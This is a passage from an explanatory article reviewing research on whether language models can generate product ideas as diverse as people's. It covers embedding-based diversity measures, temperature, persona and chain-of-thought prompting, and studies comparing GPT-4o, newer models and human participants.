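# Can Language Models Produce More Diverse Ideas Than Groups of People?

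## Background: pools of ideas and why separate model sessions repeat each other

Idea generation is the early stage of a project, when people propose many solutions to a problem before choosing which to develop. A film studio considers several hundred plot summaries and develops a few, and firms choose new products in much the same way. Since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, part of this work has moved to large language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text how to continue a piece of writing. A model produces ideas in seconds and at almost no cost, and potential buyers often like one of its ideas as much as a person's, or more. But asking one model for a fitness product in a hundred separate conversations tends to produce the same few ideas, while a hundred people would suggest a wider range.

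An idea pool is all the ideas that a set of people or model sessions produces for one task. A session is one separate conversation with a model, and researchers treat it as the counterpart of one human participant. Collective diversity is how much the ideas in a pool differ from one another, regardless of how original each idea is.

The question took shape with a short-story experiment that Doshi and Hauser (2024) reported in *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*. Some writers could take story ideas from a language model and others worked alone. Readers rated the stories that drew on AI ideas more highly, but those stories were more alike. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, describe a similar pattern in data from Lee and Chung, whose participants used ChatGPT for everyday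 problems such as choosing a present. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, call this a tragedy of the commons, in which each user gains but the market as a whole gets less variety. They think it has already begun, and cite Hao and colleagues' analysis of more than 41 million research papers, in which AI tools made individual scientists more productive while the range of topics across science shrank.

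In Doshi and Hauser's design, a person still wrote every story. Much of the later work compares a pool of ideas from people with a pool from model sessions that involve no human writer.

### Why variety matters when only the best idea counts

Sameness is not obviously a loss. If every idea in the pool is good, why should anyone mind that they resemble each other?

The standard answer comes from innovation research that predates language models. In *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010) start from the observation that most organisations would rather have 99 bad ideas and one outstanding idea than 100 merely good ones. A factory has the opposite preference because it has to scrap its bad units, whereas bad ideas are easy to ignore. Girotra and colleagues therefore treat idea generation as independent draws from a distribution of quality, and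 ask how good the best draw will be. It improves with the number of draws and with the average and spread of their quality.

For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected best of $n$ draws is

$$E[\text{best of } n] = \mu + \sigma\, m_n$$

where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from the standard curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. No exact formula for $m_n$ exists, but the lookup table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* puts it at 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 2.75 for 200. Take two pools. In one the ideas have mean 0 and spread 1. In the other the average idea is better, at 0.5, but the spread is only 0.7.

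| Ideas in the pool | Expected best, mean 0 and spread 1 | Expected best, mean 0.5 and spread 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.58 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.26 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 2.42 |

With ten ideas in each pool, the pool with the better average has a slightly better best idea. The two pools are equal at about 13 ideas, and beyond that the more variable pool has the better best idea, by a growing margin. Language models make ideas easy to generate, which encourages people to build large pools, where variability matters most.

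The result does not depend on the normal curve. Girotra and colleagues prove it for a flexible family of curves that statisticians use for extreme values, subject to a condition on the curve's shape. An earlier draft of *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* (Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich, June 2009) gives a simple example with two pools of the same size. Every idea in the first pool rates 5 out of 10, while half the ideas in the second rate 9 and half rate 1. Both pools average 5, but the best idea in the second is far better.

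A wide spread of ideas is worth much less to a group that is bad at recognising the best ones, so Girotra and colleagues include this ability as a fourth factor in their theory. In their experiment, groups whose members worked alone first and then together produced a top five that outside raters scored at about 6.0 out of 10 for business value. The five ideas those groups picked as their best scored about 4.6.

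The argument so far concerns how much ideas vary in quality, but most research on language models measures how much ideas differ in content. The two need not go together, since a hundred variations on a water bottle can range from useless to excellent. Terwiesch and colleagues compared 200 ideas from MBA students with 200 from GPT-4, all for products that college students could buy for $50 or less. GPT-4's ideas were much more alike in content, but buyers' purchase intent varied about as much across them as across the students' ideas. On that task, at least, GPT-4 still produced 35 of the 40 ideas that buyers rated highest.

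Difference in content still matters, for two reasons that the formula doesn't fully capture. First, the draws have to be independent, so Girotra and colleagues refer in their draft to the number of *distinct* ideas. Suppose a pool of 100 ideas holds only 20 concepts, each restated five times with no change in quality. Its expected best falls from 2.51 to 1.87, the value for 20 draws. Second, nobody knows at the outset which idea will succeed, so a pool that covers many different needs and products has more separate chances of success than a pool of near-copies.

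### Measuring how alike ideas are

To measure how much ideas differ in content, researchers usually turn each idea into an embedding, a list of several hundred or more numbers that a language model computes from the text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list defines an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. Terwiesch and colleagues, who used 512 numbers per idea, give an example in which the arrows for an adjustable book holder and an adjustable laptop riser point in nearly the same direction, while the arrow for a strap that attaches a water bottle to a backpack points elsewhere.

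Cosine similarity expresses this as a number. For two ideas with embeddings $a$ and $b$,

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

It equals 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Negative values are rare in practice.

A pool of $n$ ideas with embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_n$ then needs a single score, and two are in common use. Mean pairwise similarity averages over every pair of ideas:

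$$S_{\text{pair}} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

Similarity to the centre, the score that Doshi and Hauser used, compares each idea with the average of all the others:

$$S_{\text{centre}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos(e_i, c_{-i}), \qquad c_{-i} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} e_j$$

A high value of either score means the ideas in the pool are similar. Researchers often subtract the score from 1, or from 100 on a percentage scale, so that a higher number means more diversity. Terwiesch and colleagues used the pairwise score and found a diversity of 0.773 for the students' ideas and 0.585 for those of the original GPT-4.

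If all the arrows have length one and the pool is large, the two scores rank pools in the same order, because similarity to the centre is close to the square root of mean pairwise similarity. A pairwise score of 0.25, for example, corresponds to a centre score of about 0.5. The choice of embedding model, however, matters a great deal. Deng and colleagues used a different embedding model and fitness products as the task, and their human pool had a centre score of 88.4 out of 100. The students' pool would score roughly 48 after conversion by the square-root rule. This gap is not evidence that the students were more inventive, because scores from different papers are comparable only if the embedding model and the task are the same.

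Embeddings also capture wording. Deng and colleagues quote two suggestions from people that both amount to eating fruit every day but have a cosine similarity of only 0.37 because they are phrased differently. Two ideas from a model, a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, score 0.71, largely because both descriptions mention sensors, tracking and a companion app. This suggests that the measure overstates the diversity of people's ideas and understates that of models' ideas. Terwiesch and colleagues tested for this effect by having a model rephrase every idea in their human and model pools. Between 80 and 90 per cent of the gap in diversity remained, so wording explains only a small part of the gap on their task. Deng and colleagues prefer to sort each idea into a category combination, made up of a health goal, a psychological need and a product form, and count how many different combinations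 a pool contains.

### How a model writes, and what temperature does

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token given everything written so far, and a sampling procedure then picks one. The probability of a whole text $t_1 \dots t_k$ after a prompt $x$ is the product of the steps:

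$$P(t_1 \dots t_k \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} P(t_i \mid x, t_1 \dots t_{i-1})$$

Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, describes a model's outputs as a tree whose branches are the possible next tokens. Each session starts from the same root, with the same odds at every fork, whereas different people start from different roots. If a model has a 40 per cent chance of suggesting a smart water bottle first, about 40 of every 100 sessions will open with that idea, and none of those 40 users will notice the repetition.

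Why not just change the odds? There is a setting for that, called temperature. The model first gives every candidate token a raw score $z_i$, and the temperature $T$ divides the scores before they become probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1. The more likely token's probability rises to 0.94 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.67 at a temperature of 2. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely token.

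Raising the temperature makes ideas slightly more diverse, but raising it too far makes the text incoherent. With GPT-4o, Terwiesch and colleagues measured a diversity of 0.618 at temperature 0 and 0.679 at temperature 1, well below the students' 0.773, and above 1 the output often became nonsense. When Deng and colleagues raised the temperature of the same model from 1.0 to 1.5, the number of category combinations among 990 ideas rose from 89 to 97, compared with 209 for people. At 2.0 the text was too garbled to classify. Rios-Sialer also concludes from earlier research that a higher temperature adds more incoherence than novelty. This is probably because temperature makes the choice of each token more random, so a session may describe the smart bottle in less usual words, but the bottle remains the most likely idea. Some newer models, including OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol, do not offer the setting.

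### Why sessions converge

The usual account places the causes of this repetition at three points, beginning with the first stage of training. In that stage, a model learns to predict the next token in text by millions of authors. It learns their pooled patterns and does not keep each author as a separate starting point. Living people, by contrast, each hold a different small part of human knowledge, which Deng and colleagues call knowledge partitioning. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, add that predicting the next token inherently favours likely continuations and smooths over unusual ones.

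Next, in post-training, the developer teaches the model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, often by having people compare answers and then rewarding the model for the kind they chose. These judgments are also pooled, so the model moves towards answers that suit most raters. Sourati and colleagues cite evidence that this stage reduces variety of style and expression.

The last cause operates while the model is writing. Each new token depends on the text before it, so an early idea for a device that tracks progress makes more tracking devices likely. Deng and colleagues call this fixation, after the same tendency in people. Fixation limits within-session diversity, which is how much the ideas in one session vary. Pooled text and post-training mainly limit between-session diversity, which is how much sessions differ from each other, both at the start and as they continue.

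Terwiesch and colleagues found that GPT-4o's ideas were more diverse when it wrote them in long lists (a diversity of 0.679) than when each idea came from its own session (0.452, the lowest of any method in that comparison). This shows how strongly separate sessions tend towards the same starting point. The likely explanation is that a model can avoid repeating its earlier ideas when they are in its context, but a new session doesn't contain them. The result also complicates the account of fixation, because earlier text narrows what follows but also prevents outright repetition. A user who opens a new conversation for every idea in the hope of more variety will probably get less.

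Two prompting methods are supposed to counter these effects. A persona prompt tells the model to answer as a described person, and is meant to give each session a different starting point. The persona may be "ordinary", drawn at random from a large collection (for example, a retired politician who campaigned for library funding), or "creative", meaning a famous innovator.

In these studies, chain-of-thought prompting means asking the model for a list of short idea titles, then asking it to make them bolder and more different from each other, and then asking for the full ideas. This is meant to reduce the influence of the first ideas on later ones, because short titles give the model less text to condition on and the model revises them before it elaborates any.

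Researchers disagree about how far such methods can go. Deng and colleagues argue that combining ordinary personas with chain-of-thought prompting makes a pool of model ideas more varied than an equally large pool from people. Terwiesch and colleagues find that personas, mixtures of several companies' models and much larger pools bring models close to human variety but not beyond it. Dong and Yakura (2026) argue that models fall well short of the variety of real groups and cannot reproduce it.

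## The view that combined prompting takes models past people

Deng and colleagues hold the most optimistic position. When each GPT-4o session both answered as a different ordinary person and followed the chain-of-thought steps, 83 sessions produced a more varied pool of product ideas than 83 people did. This central result is the same in the first version of their paper, released in February 2026, and the November revision. In the revised version, the model pool contains 240 category combinations and the human pool 196. As far as they know, they are the first to show that prompting can make a model's ideas more diverse than people's.

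They also have a theory of why the recipe works. They first asked why separate sessions resemble one another, worked out which prompts ought to help and how, and then checked each step. The theory matters as much as the result because, if they are right about the causes, the recipe should carry over to other tasks and models. There would be little reason to expect that if two prompts merely happened to do well on fitness products.

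### Two causes and two remedies

Most earlier work measured only the pool as a whole, which mixes up between-session and within-session diversity. Deng and colleagues keep them apart.

They illustrate knowledge partitioning with animals. Asked to name one, a vet might say dog, an artist peacock and a traveller greyhound. If all three then hear the word "giraffe", the vet may think of another mammal, the artist of another long-necked animal, and the traveller of another animal from the same region. So partitioning makes a group more varied because its members start with different ideas and also move on from the same idea in different directions.

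A model learns from texts by vets, artists and travellers, but it pools their associations, and every session draws on the same mixture. The theory therefore predicts that first ideas from separate sessions will be much more alike than first ideas from separate people. Comparing first ideas rules out fixation as an explanation, because no other ideas come before them in the session.

If the trouble is that all sessions draw on one mixture, a persona might help by tilting it. Deng and colleagues think a persona is only a cue that makes some parts of the model's knowledge more likely to come up, so it doesn't lend the model the talent of the person it imitates. They therefore choose personas for how much they differ from each other, regardless of how creative the people are. Famous innovators may be a poor choice because writers tend to mention them together, so the model's associations with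 them overlap. A college student who enjoys Zumba and an old lady who gossips online about politicians have much less in common. Deng and colleagues therefore predict that ordinary personas will work better than creative ones. This contradicts earlier advice, including that in *Ideation with Generative AI* (De Freitas, Nave and Puntoni, 2025), to have the model answer as someone like Steve Jobs or Elon Musk.

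Fixation occurs within one person's thinking or one session with a model. Psychologists have studied it since the 1940s. People who have found one way into a problem tend to keep using it, and experts can do worse than outsiders because their knowledge leads them quickly to familiar answers. De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026), in *Innovating with Generative AI*, use the same two-part account in their wider survey of AI in product development. They add that post-training can deepen a model's fixation if the people who rate its answers prefer conventional ones, and that fixation can spread from the model to its user, since someone who has just read ten typical ideas finds it harder to think of others. Toubia is an author of both papers, so their agreement is not independent support.

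Deng and colleagues adapted the chain-of-thought prompt in *Ideation with Generative AI* to counter fixation. The original prompt instructs the model to generate 30 titles, revise them so that no two ideas are the same, and then write descriptions of 40 to 80 words.

Personas could make sessions differ more from one another, but they should do little to vary the ideas within a session and might make those ideas more alike. A model that answers as a retired politician for ten ideas in a row may give only ideas that suit a politician. Chain-of-thought prompting can spread out the ideas within one session, but a hundred sessions that start from the same mixture will mostly produce the same range of ideas. This is why Deng and colleagues expected the two methods together to do better than either alone.

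### Counting variety by category

Deng and colleagues measure diversity by counting category combinations and use embeddings only as a check. GPT-4o sorted the ideas in three passes. It first gave each idea detailed labels for its health goal, the psychological need it serves and its product form. It then merged these labels into a short list without overlaps, and finally relabelled every idea from that list.

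The final scheme has three dimensions, made up of nine health goals, nine needs and ten product forms, for a total of 28 categories. The goals include Strength & Muscle and Recovery & Injury, the needs include Fun & Engagement and Convenience & Access, and the forms include apps, wearables and furniture. Each idea gets exactly one category from each dimension, which allows 810 combinations. For example, a portable dumbbell set to take on holiday is classified as Strength & Muscle, Convenience & Access, and Traditional Equipment.

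Deng and colleagues use two product ideas to show how they measure distance:

| | Health goal | Psychological need | Product form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea 1 | Cardio & Endurance | Progress & Mastery | Subscription / Coaching |
| Idea 2 | Strength & Muscle | Progress & Mastery | Smart Equipment |

The ideas have different goals and forms but serve the same need, so the distance between them is 2 out of a possible 3. A pool that held only these two would cover five of the 28 categories, three from the first idea and two more from the second, and two of the 810 combinations. For a pool of $n$ ideas, the mean distance is the average over all pairs:

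$$d = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \sum_{k=1}^{3} \mathbf{1}\left[c_{ik} \neq c_{jk}\right]$$

Here $c_{ik}$ is the category of idea $i$ on dimension $k$, and the bracket equals 1 when two ideas differ on that dimension and 0 when they match.

Deng and colleagues use the same tally to measure fixation. After each of a session's ten ideas, they count how many categories the session has used so far, which gives 3 and then 5 in the example above. They fit a straight line $C_i = \alpha + \beta i$ to these running totals, where $C_i$ is the total after idea $i$. The slope $\beta$ is roughly the number of new categories each further idea adds, so a low slope means strong fixation. The slope would be 0 if a session repeated one idea ten times, while the total would rise by 3 per idea if it never reused a category, until the 28 categories ran out at the tenth idea. At a slope of 1, a typical new idea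 shares two of its three categories with earlier ideas in the session.

To measure how much sessions differ at the start, they apply the same counts to only the first idea from each of ten people or ten sessions, which together can cover at most ten combinations. They also score pools of 100 ideas by drawing ten people or ten sessions at random, counting the categories and combinations in everything those ten wrote, and averaging over 100 such draws.

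The measure is coarse. Two quite different apps that get beginners to run further can fall under the same combination, and a silly product counts as much as a sensible one.

### Study 1: ordinary personas reach the human level

Deng and colleagues recruited 121 people through Prolific, an online service that pays people to take part in research. Each person wrote ten ideas for fitness products, one at a time. The researchers then dropped anyone who had spent more than a tenth of the session on other screens, which left 99 people. This precaution matters because people who secretly used ChatGPT would make the human ideas look like a model's.

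GPT-4o completed 99 sessions per condition. In each session it also wrote ten ideas one at a time, with its earlier ideas included in each new request. Default sessions included only the task. In the persona conditions, each session had its own persona, either an ordinary one drawn at random from a public collection of synthetic profiles or a creative one from a list of fitness entrepreneurs such as the co-founders of Peloton and Fitbit.

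| | Combinations in all 990 ideas | Combinations in 100 ideas from ten participants | Mean distance (0 to 3) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 208 | 59.2 | 2.40 | 1.020 |
| Default model | 89 | 39.5 | 2.05 | 1.023 |
| Creative personas | 164 | 50.4 | 2.28 | 0.985 |
| Ordinary personas | 208 | 57.4 | 2.36 | 0.875 |

The default pool has fewer than half as many combinations as the human one. The slopes for people and for the default model are almost identical, at about one new category per idea, far below the maximum of 3. A single session therefore ranges about as widely as a single person, so the default pool must be narrower for some other reason.

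Individual sessions match individual people but fall far behind as a group because the same combinations recur across sessions more often than across people. In the February version, one session's ten ideas covered 8.7 different combinations on average, and one person's covered 8.4. Over 99 sessions that adds up to about 860, but the whole pool contains only 89 different combinations, so each one turned up in nearly ten sessions on average. Each combination in the human pool turned up in about four people's lists.

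Most default sessions had already converged by their first idea, before any idea could influence the next. The first ideas of ten people covered 14.3 categories and about nine different combinations, while those of ten default sessions covered 8.7 categories and about six combinations. The mean distance between first ideas was roughly 1.5 for the sessions and 2.4 for people.

Ordinary personas closed this gap. In the February figures, the first ideas from ten such sessions covered 14.35 categories and 9.43 combinations, compared with 14.51 and 9.17 for people. Creative personas only narrowed the gap, with 12.63 categories and 8.50 combinations. The model conditions ranked in the same order by distance between sessions in an embedding space. So the prediction about ordinary people and famous innovators held, at least for this model and product type.

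Ordinary personas also had the predicted drawback. They cut the slope from 1.023 to 0.875, so a session ended up with about 1.3 fewer categories over its remaining nine ideas. Creative personas had no clear effect on the slope. Deng and colleagues speculate that an ordinary persona supplies concrete, everyday details that hold the model to one path, while the image of an entrepreneur is vaguer. Personas alone brought the model level with people but not past them. The full pools tied at 208, and people kept a small lead in pools of 100 ideas.

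An experiment in the February version tested whether varied starting points alone would work as well as personas. Each session received a different person's first idea and wrote nine more. These later ideas covered 38.2 combinations in groups of ten sessions, the same as without the borrowed idea, and the number of categories did not change either. The paper concludes that partitioning affects the route a session takes as well as its starting point, as in the giraffe example. A persona applies throughout the session, which could explain why it increases diversity when a single borrowed idea does not.

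This result, however, is hard to reconcile with the other half of the theory. If early ideas strongly steer later ones, then 99 different starting ideas should have sent the sessions in different directions and widened the pool, but they did not. A session may instead reuse categories because the model draws on a narrow range throughout, whatever it wrote first. The slope can't separate these explanations because it measures how quickly a session runs out of new categories, not whether early ideas caused later ones. The evidence that models lack partitioning is therefore stronger than the evidence that fixation, in the sense of early ideas steering later ones, holds them back. This may not matter much in practice, since a prompt that makes a session range more widely is useful under either explanation.

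### Study 2: chain-of-thought prompting on top

In the second study, GPT-4o followed the chain-of-thought steps and wrote all ten ideas, one sentence each, in a single reply. A new group of people went through equivalent steps, which did not make their ideas more varied. Only 83 of them passed the check for time spent on other screens, so Deng and colleagues cut every pool to 83 participants and 830 ideas.

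| 830 ideas per pool | Category combinations |
|---|---|
| People, ordinary instructions | 196 |
| Default model | 85 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting alone | 152 |
| Ordinary personas alone | 190 |
| Ordinary personas and chain-of-thought prompting | 240 |

Chain-of-thought prompting alone nearly doubled the number of combinations in the default pool but left it well short of people. Using it with ordinary personas gave the model 22 per cent more combinations than people. In the February figures the lead was 26 per cent, with 248 combinations to people's 197; such counts change a little each time GPT-4o sorts the ideas. The model led by putting goals, needs and product forms together in more ways, not by finding ones that people had missed. In the February figures, the human pool covered all 28 single categories and the combined-prompting pool covered 27.

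The slopes in the February version fit the theory. Chain-of-thought prompting raised the default model's slope from 1.013 to 1.363 and that of the persona sessions from 0.876 to 1.086. The second increase more than made up for the drop that personas had caused, and it left the sessions slightly above people, whose slope was 1.035. The prompt had little effect on the starting points. Ten first ideas from default sessions covered 8.7 categories without it and 9.3 with it, compared with 14.3 for people. Each method acts mostly on the problem it is meant for, which is the best evidence in the paper that the two problems are separate.

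In the February version, pools of 100 ideas from ten combined-prompt sessions covered 65.4 combinations on average, compared with 59.7 for pools from ten people. Most of the paper's comparisons of this kind have very small p-values, but these come from comparing the averages of 100 random draws from the same participants, and more draws would shrink them further without adding any people. The spread of the draws is more informative. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, it implies that a random group of ten sessions beats a random group of ten people about four times in five, which is a clear advantage.

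Two features of the design make it harder to say what produced the lead. The combined prompt includes steps that the separate prompts lack. It tells the model to think first about what the persona would value in a fitness product, and later to consider how the persona would approach or modify each idea. Some of the gain may come from those extra steps. The model also wrote its list all at once, whereas people wrote their ideas one at a time. When Deng and colleagues applied the revision step to ideas that the persona sessions had written one by one, the lead shrank to 203 combinations against 196.

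*IDEAFix*, by another group (Carichon, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), supports the idea that models settle on familiar solutions and that instructions can help them move beyond these. The study gave five models, including GPT-4o, 81 design briefs, such as an irrigation system or a way of buying train tickets online. It varied the adjective attached to each brief and tried 25 prompts. Two were plain requests, and most of the others followed methods that design teams use, such as brainstorming and TRIZ, a procedure for solving engineering problems. Four were written for models. In one approach among these four, which resembles chain-of-thought prompting, the model lists its ideas, sorts them into categories and then looks for new ideas outside those categories. Simple prompts could make the solutions more original, but the solutions remained similar across models.

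That fits the split between fixation and partitioning quite well. Carichon and colleagues did not test assigning a persona, and on Deng and colleagues' account, an instruction to avoid the obvious should make each list more varied but do little to make different lists less alike. However, Carichon and colleagues' test is looser than Study 2, because they scored ideas by embedding distance and measured novelty against the output of the plain prompts rather than a pool of ideas from people.

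### The same recipe in newer models

These studies used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. Deng and colleagues argue that their findings should hold for other models, because developers generally train them the same way, first on pooled text and then on pooled preferences. They cite Jiang and colleagues' study of more than 70 models, which found that each model repeats itself and that different models independently arrive at similar answers. For the revised paper, they also reran the conditions with Google's gemini-3.1-pro-preview and OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol.

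| Category combinations | GPT-4o | gemini-3.1-pro-preview | gpt-5.6-sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default model | 89 | 63 | 68 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting alone | 152 (of 830 ideas) | 135 | 144 |
| Creative personas | 164 | 196 | 172 |
| Ordinary personas | 208 | 215 | 198 |
| Ordinary personas and chain-of-thought prompting | 240 (of 830 ideas) | 274 | 263 |
| People | 208 (196 of 830 ideas) | 208 | 208 |

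With up to 990 ideas in each pool, the combined prompts beat people by 32 per cent on the Gemini model and by 26 per cent on gpt-5.6-sol. For all three models, the default pool was the narrowest and the combined pool the widest. The slopes also repeat the pattern. On gpt-5.6-sol, ordinary personas lowered the slope from 0.992 to 0.816, and the combined prompts raised it to 1.215. On the Gemini model, the slope fell from 0.895 to 0.680 and then rose to 0.995. A typical Gemini session was still slightly narrower than a typical person, so the Gemini pool leads because its sessions differ from one another, not because individual sessions are unusually wide-ranging.

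The combined prompts' lead over people grows with the size of the pool. With ten sessions against ten people, they led by only 6 per cent on the Gemini model and 15 per cent on gpt-5.6-sol. With 99 against 99, the leads were 32 and 26 per cent. GPT-4o's lead also grew with the pool, from 10 per cent to 26 in the February figures. The ideas of additional people overlapped more with the existing pool than those from additional persona sessions did. So a firm that wants a thousand ideas might notice a difference, but a team that needs a few dozen will notice little.

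These replications are good evidence that the effect does not depend on a peculiarity of GPT-4o. They are weaker evidence about people, because the human figure of 208 comes from the same 99 Prolific participants every time, who each wrote ten short ideas for one kind of product. If those participants happened to be less varied than some other group, such as one recruited for its mix of professions, all three comparisons would be biased in the models' favor. Testing for this would require new people and new tasks rather than more models.

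### What firms should do with it

Deng and colleagues conclude from their results that managers should stop using bare requests and should not settle for generic ones, such as an instruction to act as a creative expert. They recommend that managers instead build their own collections of varied personas that reflect their customers and markets, and combine them with chain-of-thought prompting. Recruiting people with different backgrounds and expertise is expensive and hard to scale, while a persona takes only a line of text. They argue that variety has to be introduced when ideas are generated, because later screening can improve the ideas a firm has but can't add ones that nobody proposed.

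They also see personas as a way out of the tragedy of the commons. Firms with different personas would search different areas and so stay distinct even when everyone uses AI. A private collection of personas could even become a lasting competitive advantage. Their experiments don't test this last step, which depends on how different firms' pools compare, because they measured only one pool at a time.

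They also did not measure the quality of the ideas. They leave it to future work with human raters to find out whether the extra variety reduces novelty, feasibility or usefulness. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants the best idea and not just a wide range. An instruction to be bolder could lower the average quality, and the category counts would not show it.

De Freitas and colleagues also think that chain-of-thought prompting is limited to ideas that existing knowledge already makes accessible. Some of the most novel products come from lead users, people with extreme needs who built something for themselves because existing products had failed them. Much of what lead users know comes from practice and was never written down, so a model trained on text probably doesn't have it, whichever persona it adopts. For ideas of this kind, De Freitas and colleagues recommend programmes that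 involve lead users directly, and fieldwork that brings researchers close to the problem.

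## The view that models come close to human variety but do not pass it

Personas and chain-of-thought prompting had stood out in earlier work at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school. Christian Terwiesch and several co-authors there have compared GPT-4 with MBA students since 2023, and they are more cautious than Deng and colleagues. In their experiments, several methods make a model's ideas nearly as varied as people's, but none makes them more varied.

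### Thirty-five prompts for one product brief

Girotra, Meincke and colleagues (2023) reported in *Ideas Are Dimes A Dozen* that GPT-4 had better product ideas than students at an elite university, but left open how much those ideas resembled each other. Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024) took up that question in *Prompting Diverse Ideas*. They tried 35 prompts on one task, proposing a physical product for American college students that could sell for less than about $50. For nearly every prompt, they ran ten sessions, and GPT-4 wrote 100 ideas in each. They computed the mean pairwise similarity of the ideas within each session and averaged the ten results, so a lower number means more variety.

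| Source of the ideas | Mean pairwise similarity |
|---|---|
| MBA students | 0.243 |
| Chain-of-thought prompt | 0.255 |
| "You are an extremely creative entrepreneur" | 0.348 |
| "You are Steve Jobs" | 0.368 |
| Promise of a $200 tip | 0.374 |
| Threat to turn the model off | 0.375 |
| Plain prompt | 0.377 |
| "You are the most boring person alive" | 0.383 |
| Text on brainstorming from the *Harvard Business Review* | 0.387 |
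| Examples of good ideas | 0.403 |
| Examples plus their similarity scores | 0.432 |

Meincke and colleagues give example pairs for comparison. A heated mug and a desk lamp score 0.36, a hand-crank phone charger and a binder with a built-in battery score 0.69, and two small sewing kits score 0.82. With an average of 0.377, a typical pair of GPT-4's ideas is about as related as the mug and the lamp, so its list is not made up of near-copies. A typical pair of students' ideas has less in common.

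Most of the prompting tricks had almost no effect. The scores for the Steve Jobs persona and the "most boring person alive" persona differed by 0.015, which fits Deng and colleagues' view that a persona doesn't give the model that person's talent. But this was a poor test of personas, because each pool of 100 ideas came from one session with one persona. Deng and colleagues say personas are useful for making sessions differ from one another, which this design couldn't test.

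Chain-of-thought prompting closed about nine tenths of the gap between the plain prompt and the students, but some of that gain may come from a change of model. The original GPT-4 could not hold enough text for the procedure, so Meincke and colleagues ran it on a newer version, gpt4-1106-preview, while the plain prompt's similarity score of 0.377 comes from the older one. When they ran both prompts on the newer version, the chain-of-thought prompt kept an advantage. But when the group later gave a plain prompt to a subsequent release of GPT-4 Turbo, the line that began with that preview, similarity was only 0.244. Meincke and colleagues also removed about 15 per cent of runs, in which the model labelled its first list bold enough and skipped the revision, though someone using the prompt at work would get those runs too.

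They also measured how soon a session runs dry. On the newer version, each prompt produced about 1,200 ideas in one long conversation, and the researchers compared every new idea with the most similar earlier one. The chain-of-thought prompt's advantage was largest between 100 and 500 ideas and had vanished by about 750 or 800. To estimate how many ideas each prompt could ever yield, they borrowed a method that ecologists use to count fish by marking them and throwing them back. If a prompt can reach $T$ different ideas, and each is equally likely at every draw, then $N$ draws should turn up

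$$u = T\left(1 - e^{-N/T}\right)$$

distinct ones. Two ideas counted as the same if their similarity was 0.8 or more. With the chain-of-thought prompt, 11.7 per cent of ideas were repeats, which leaves about 1,060 distinct ideas out of 1,200 and gives a $T$ of about 4,700. The plain prompt's figure was about 3,700.

But the assumption that all ideas are equally likely is false. In a sample of about 1,200 ideas from all the prompts, a collapsible laundry hamper and a portable smoothie maker each appeared 30 times. Common ideas like these make repeats occur sooner, which lowers the estimate, so the two figures are more useful for comparing the prompts than as counts of ideas.

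In 2025 the group turned to studying people who work with a chatbot. In one task from Lee and Chung's data, participants invented a toy using a brick and a fan. The Mack Institute's *New in Nature* reports that 94 per cent of the ideas from ChatGPT users had overlapping concepts.

### Better ideas from a narrower range

In a 2026 study, Terwiesch and colleagues returned to the $50 student product with more tests. The human ideas came from 50 MBA students who took a product design course in 2021, before language models were widely used. The students came up with ideas independently, and the researchers drew 200 at random from the several hundred the class pooled. One student suggested a high-heeled shoe whose heel folds down for walking.

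The March 2023 version of GPT-4 supplied another 200 ideas. For half, the prompt contained only the students' brief, and for the other half it also included six ideas that had scored well in another class. GPT-4 wrote ten ideas at a time. Since it could hold only about 80 in memory, the researchers gave it short summaries of its earlier ideas and told it not to repeat them, so any similarity among its ideas arose despite that instruction.

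College-age Americans then rated the ideas on a five-point scale from "definitely would not purchase" to "definitely would purchase", and the researchers converted the ratings to percentages. Each idea got about 20 ratings. A separate panel rated how novel each idea was compared with products they had seen.

| | Students | GPT-4, brief only | GPT-4, brief and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of ideas | 200 | 100 | 100 |
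| Mean purchase intent | 40.4% | 46.4% | 49.3% |
| Ideas in the top 40 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Mean novelty | 40.6% | 36.7% | 36.1% |
| Mean pairwise similarity | 0.221 | 0.414 | 0.428 |

Terwiesch and colleagues found that GPT-4's ideas were seven times as likely as the students' to rank in the top tenth, with 35 of the top 40 coming from GPT-4 and 5 from the students. GPT-4's advantage is well supported, since its ideas scored higher across the whole range of quality. The exact ratio is less certain because so few student ideas made the top 40. If two or three more had, the ratio would have been between four and five.

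To test whether GPT-4's ideas scored higher only because they were better written, the researchers had a model rewrite the students' ideas in GPT-4's style. Purchase intent rose by less than one percentage point. The panel that rated the rewrites also rated the students' original texts, giving them an average of 55.6 per cent. The first panel, which saw the same texts mixed with GPT-4's ideas, had given them 40.4 per cent. The students' ideas may have looked weaker beside GPT-4's, or the second panel may have been more generous. Either way, the percentages can be used to rank ideas within one panel but are a poor guide to how many people would buy anything.

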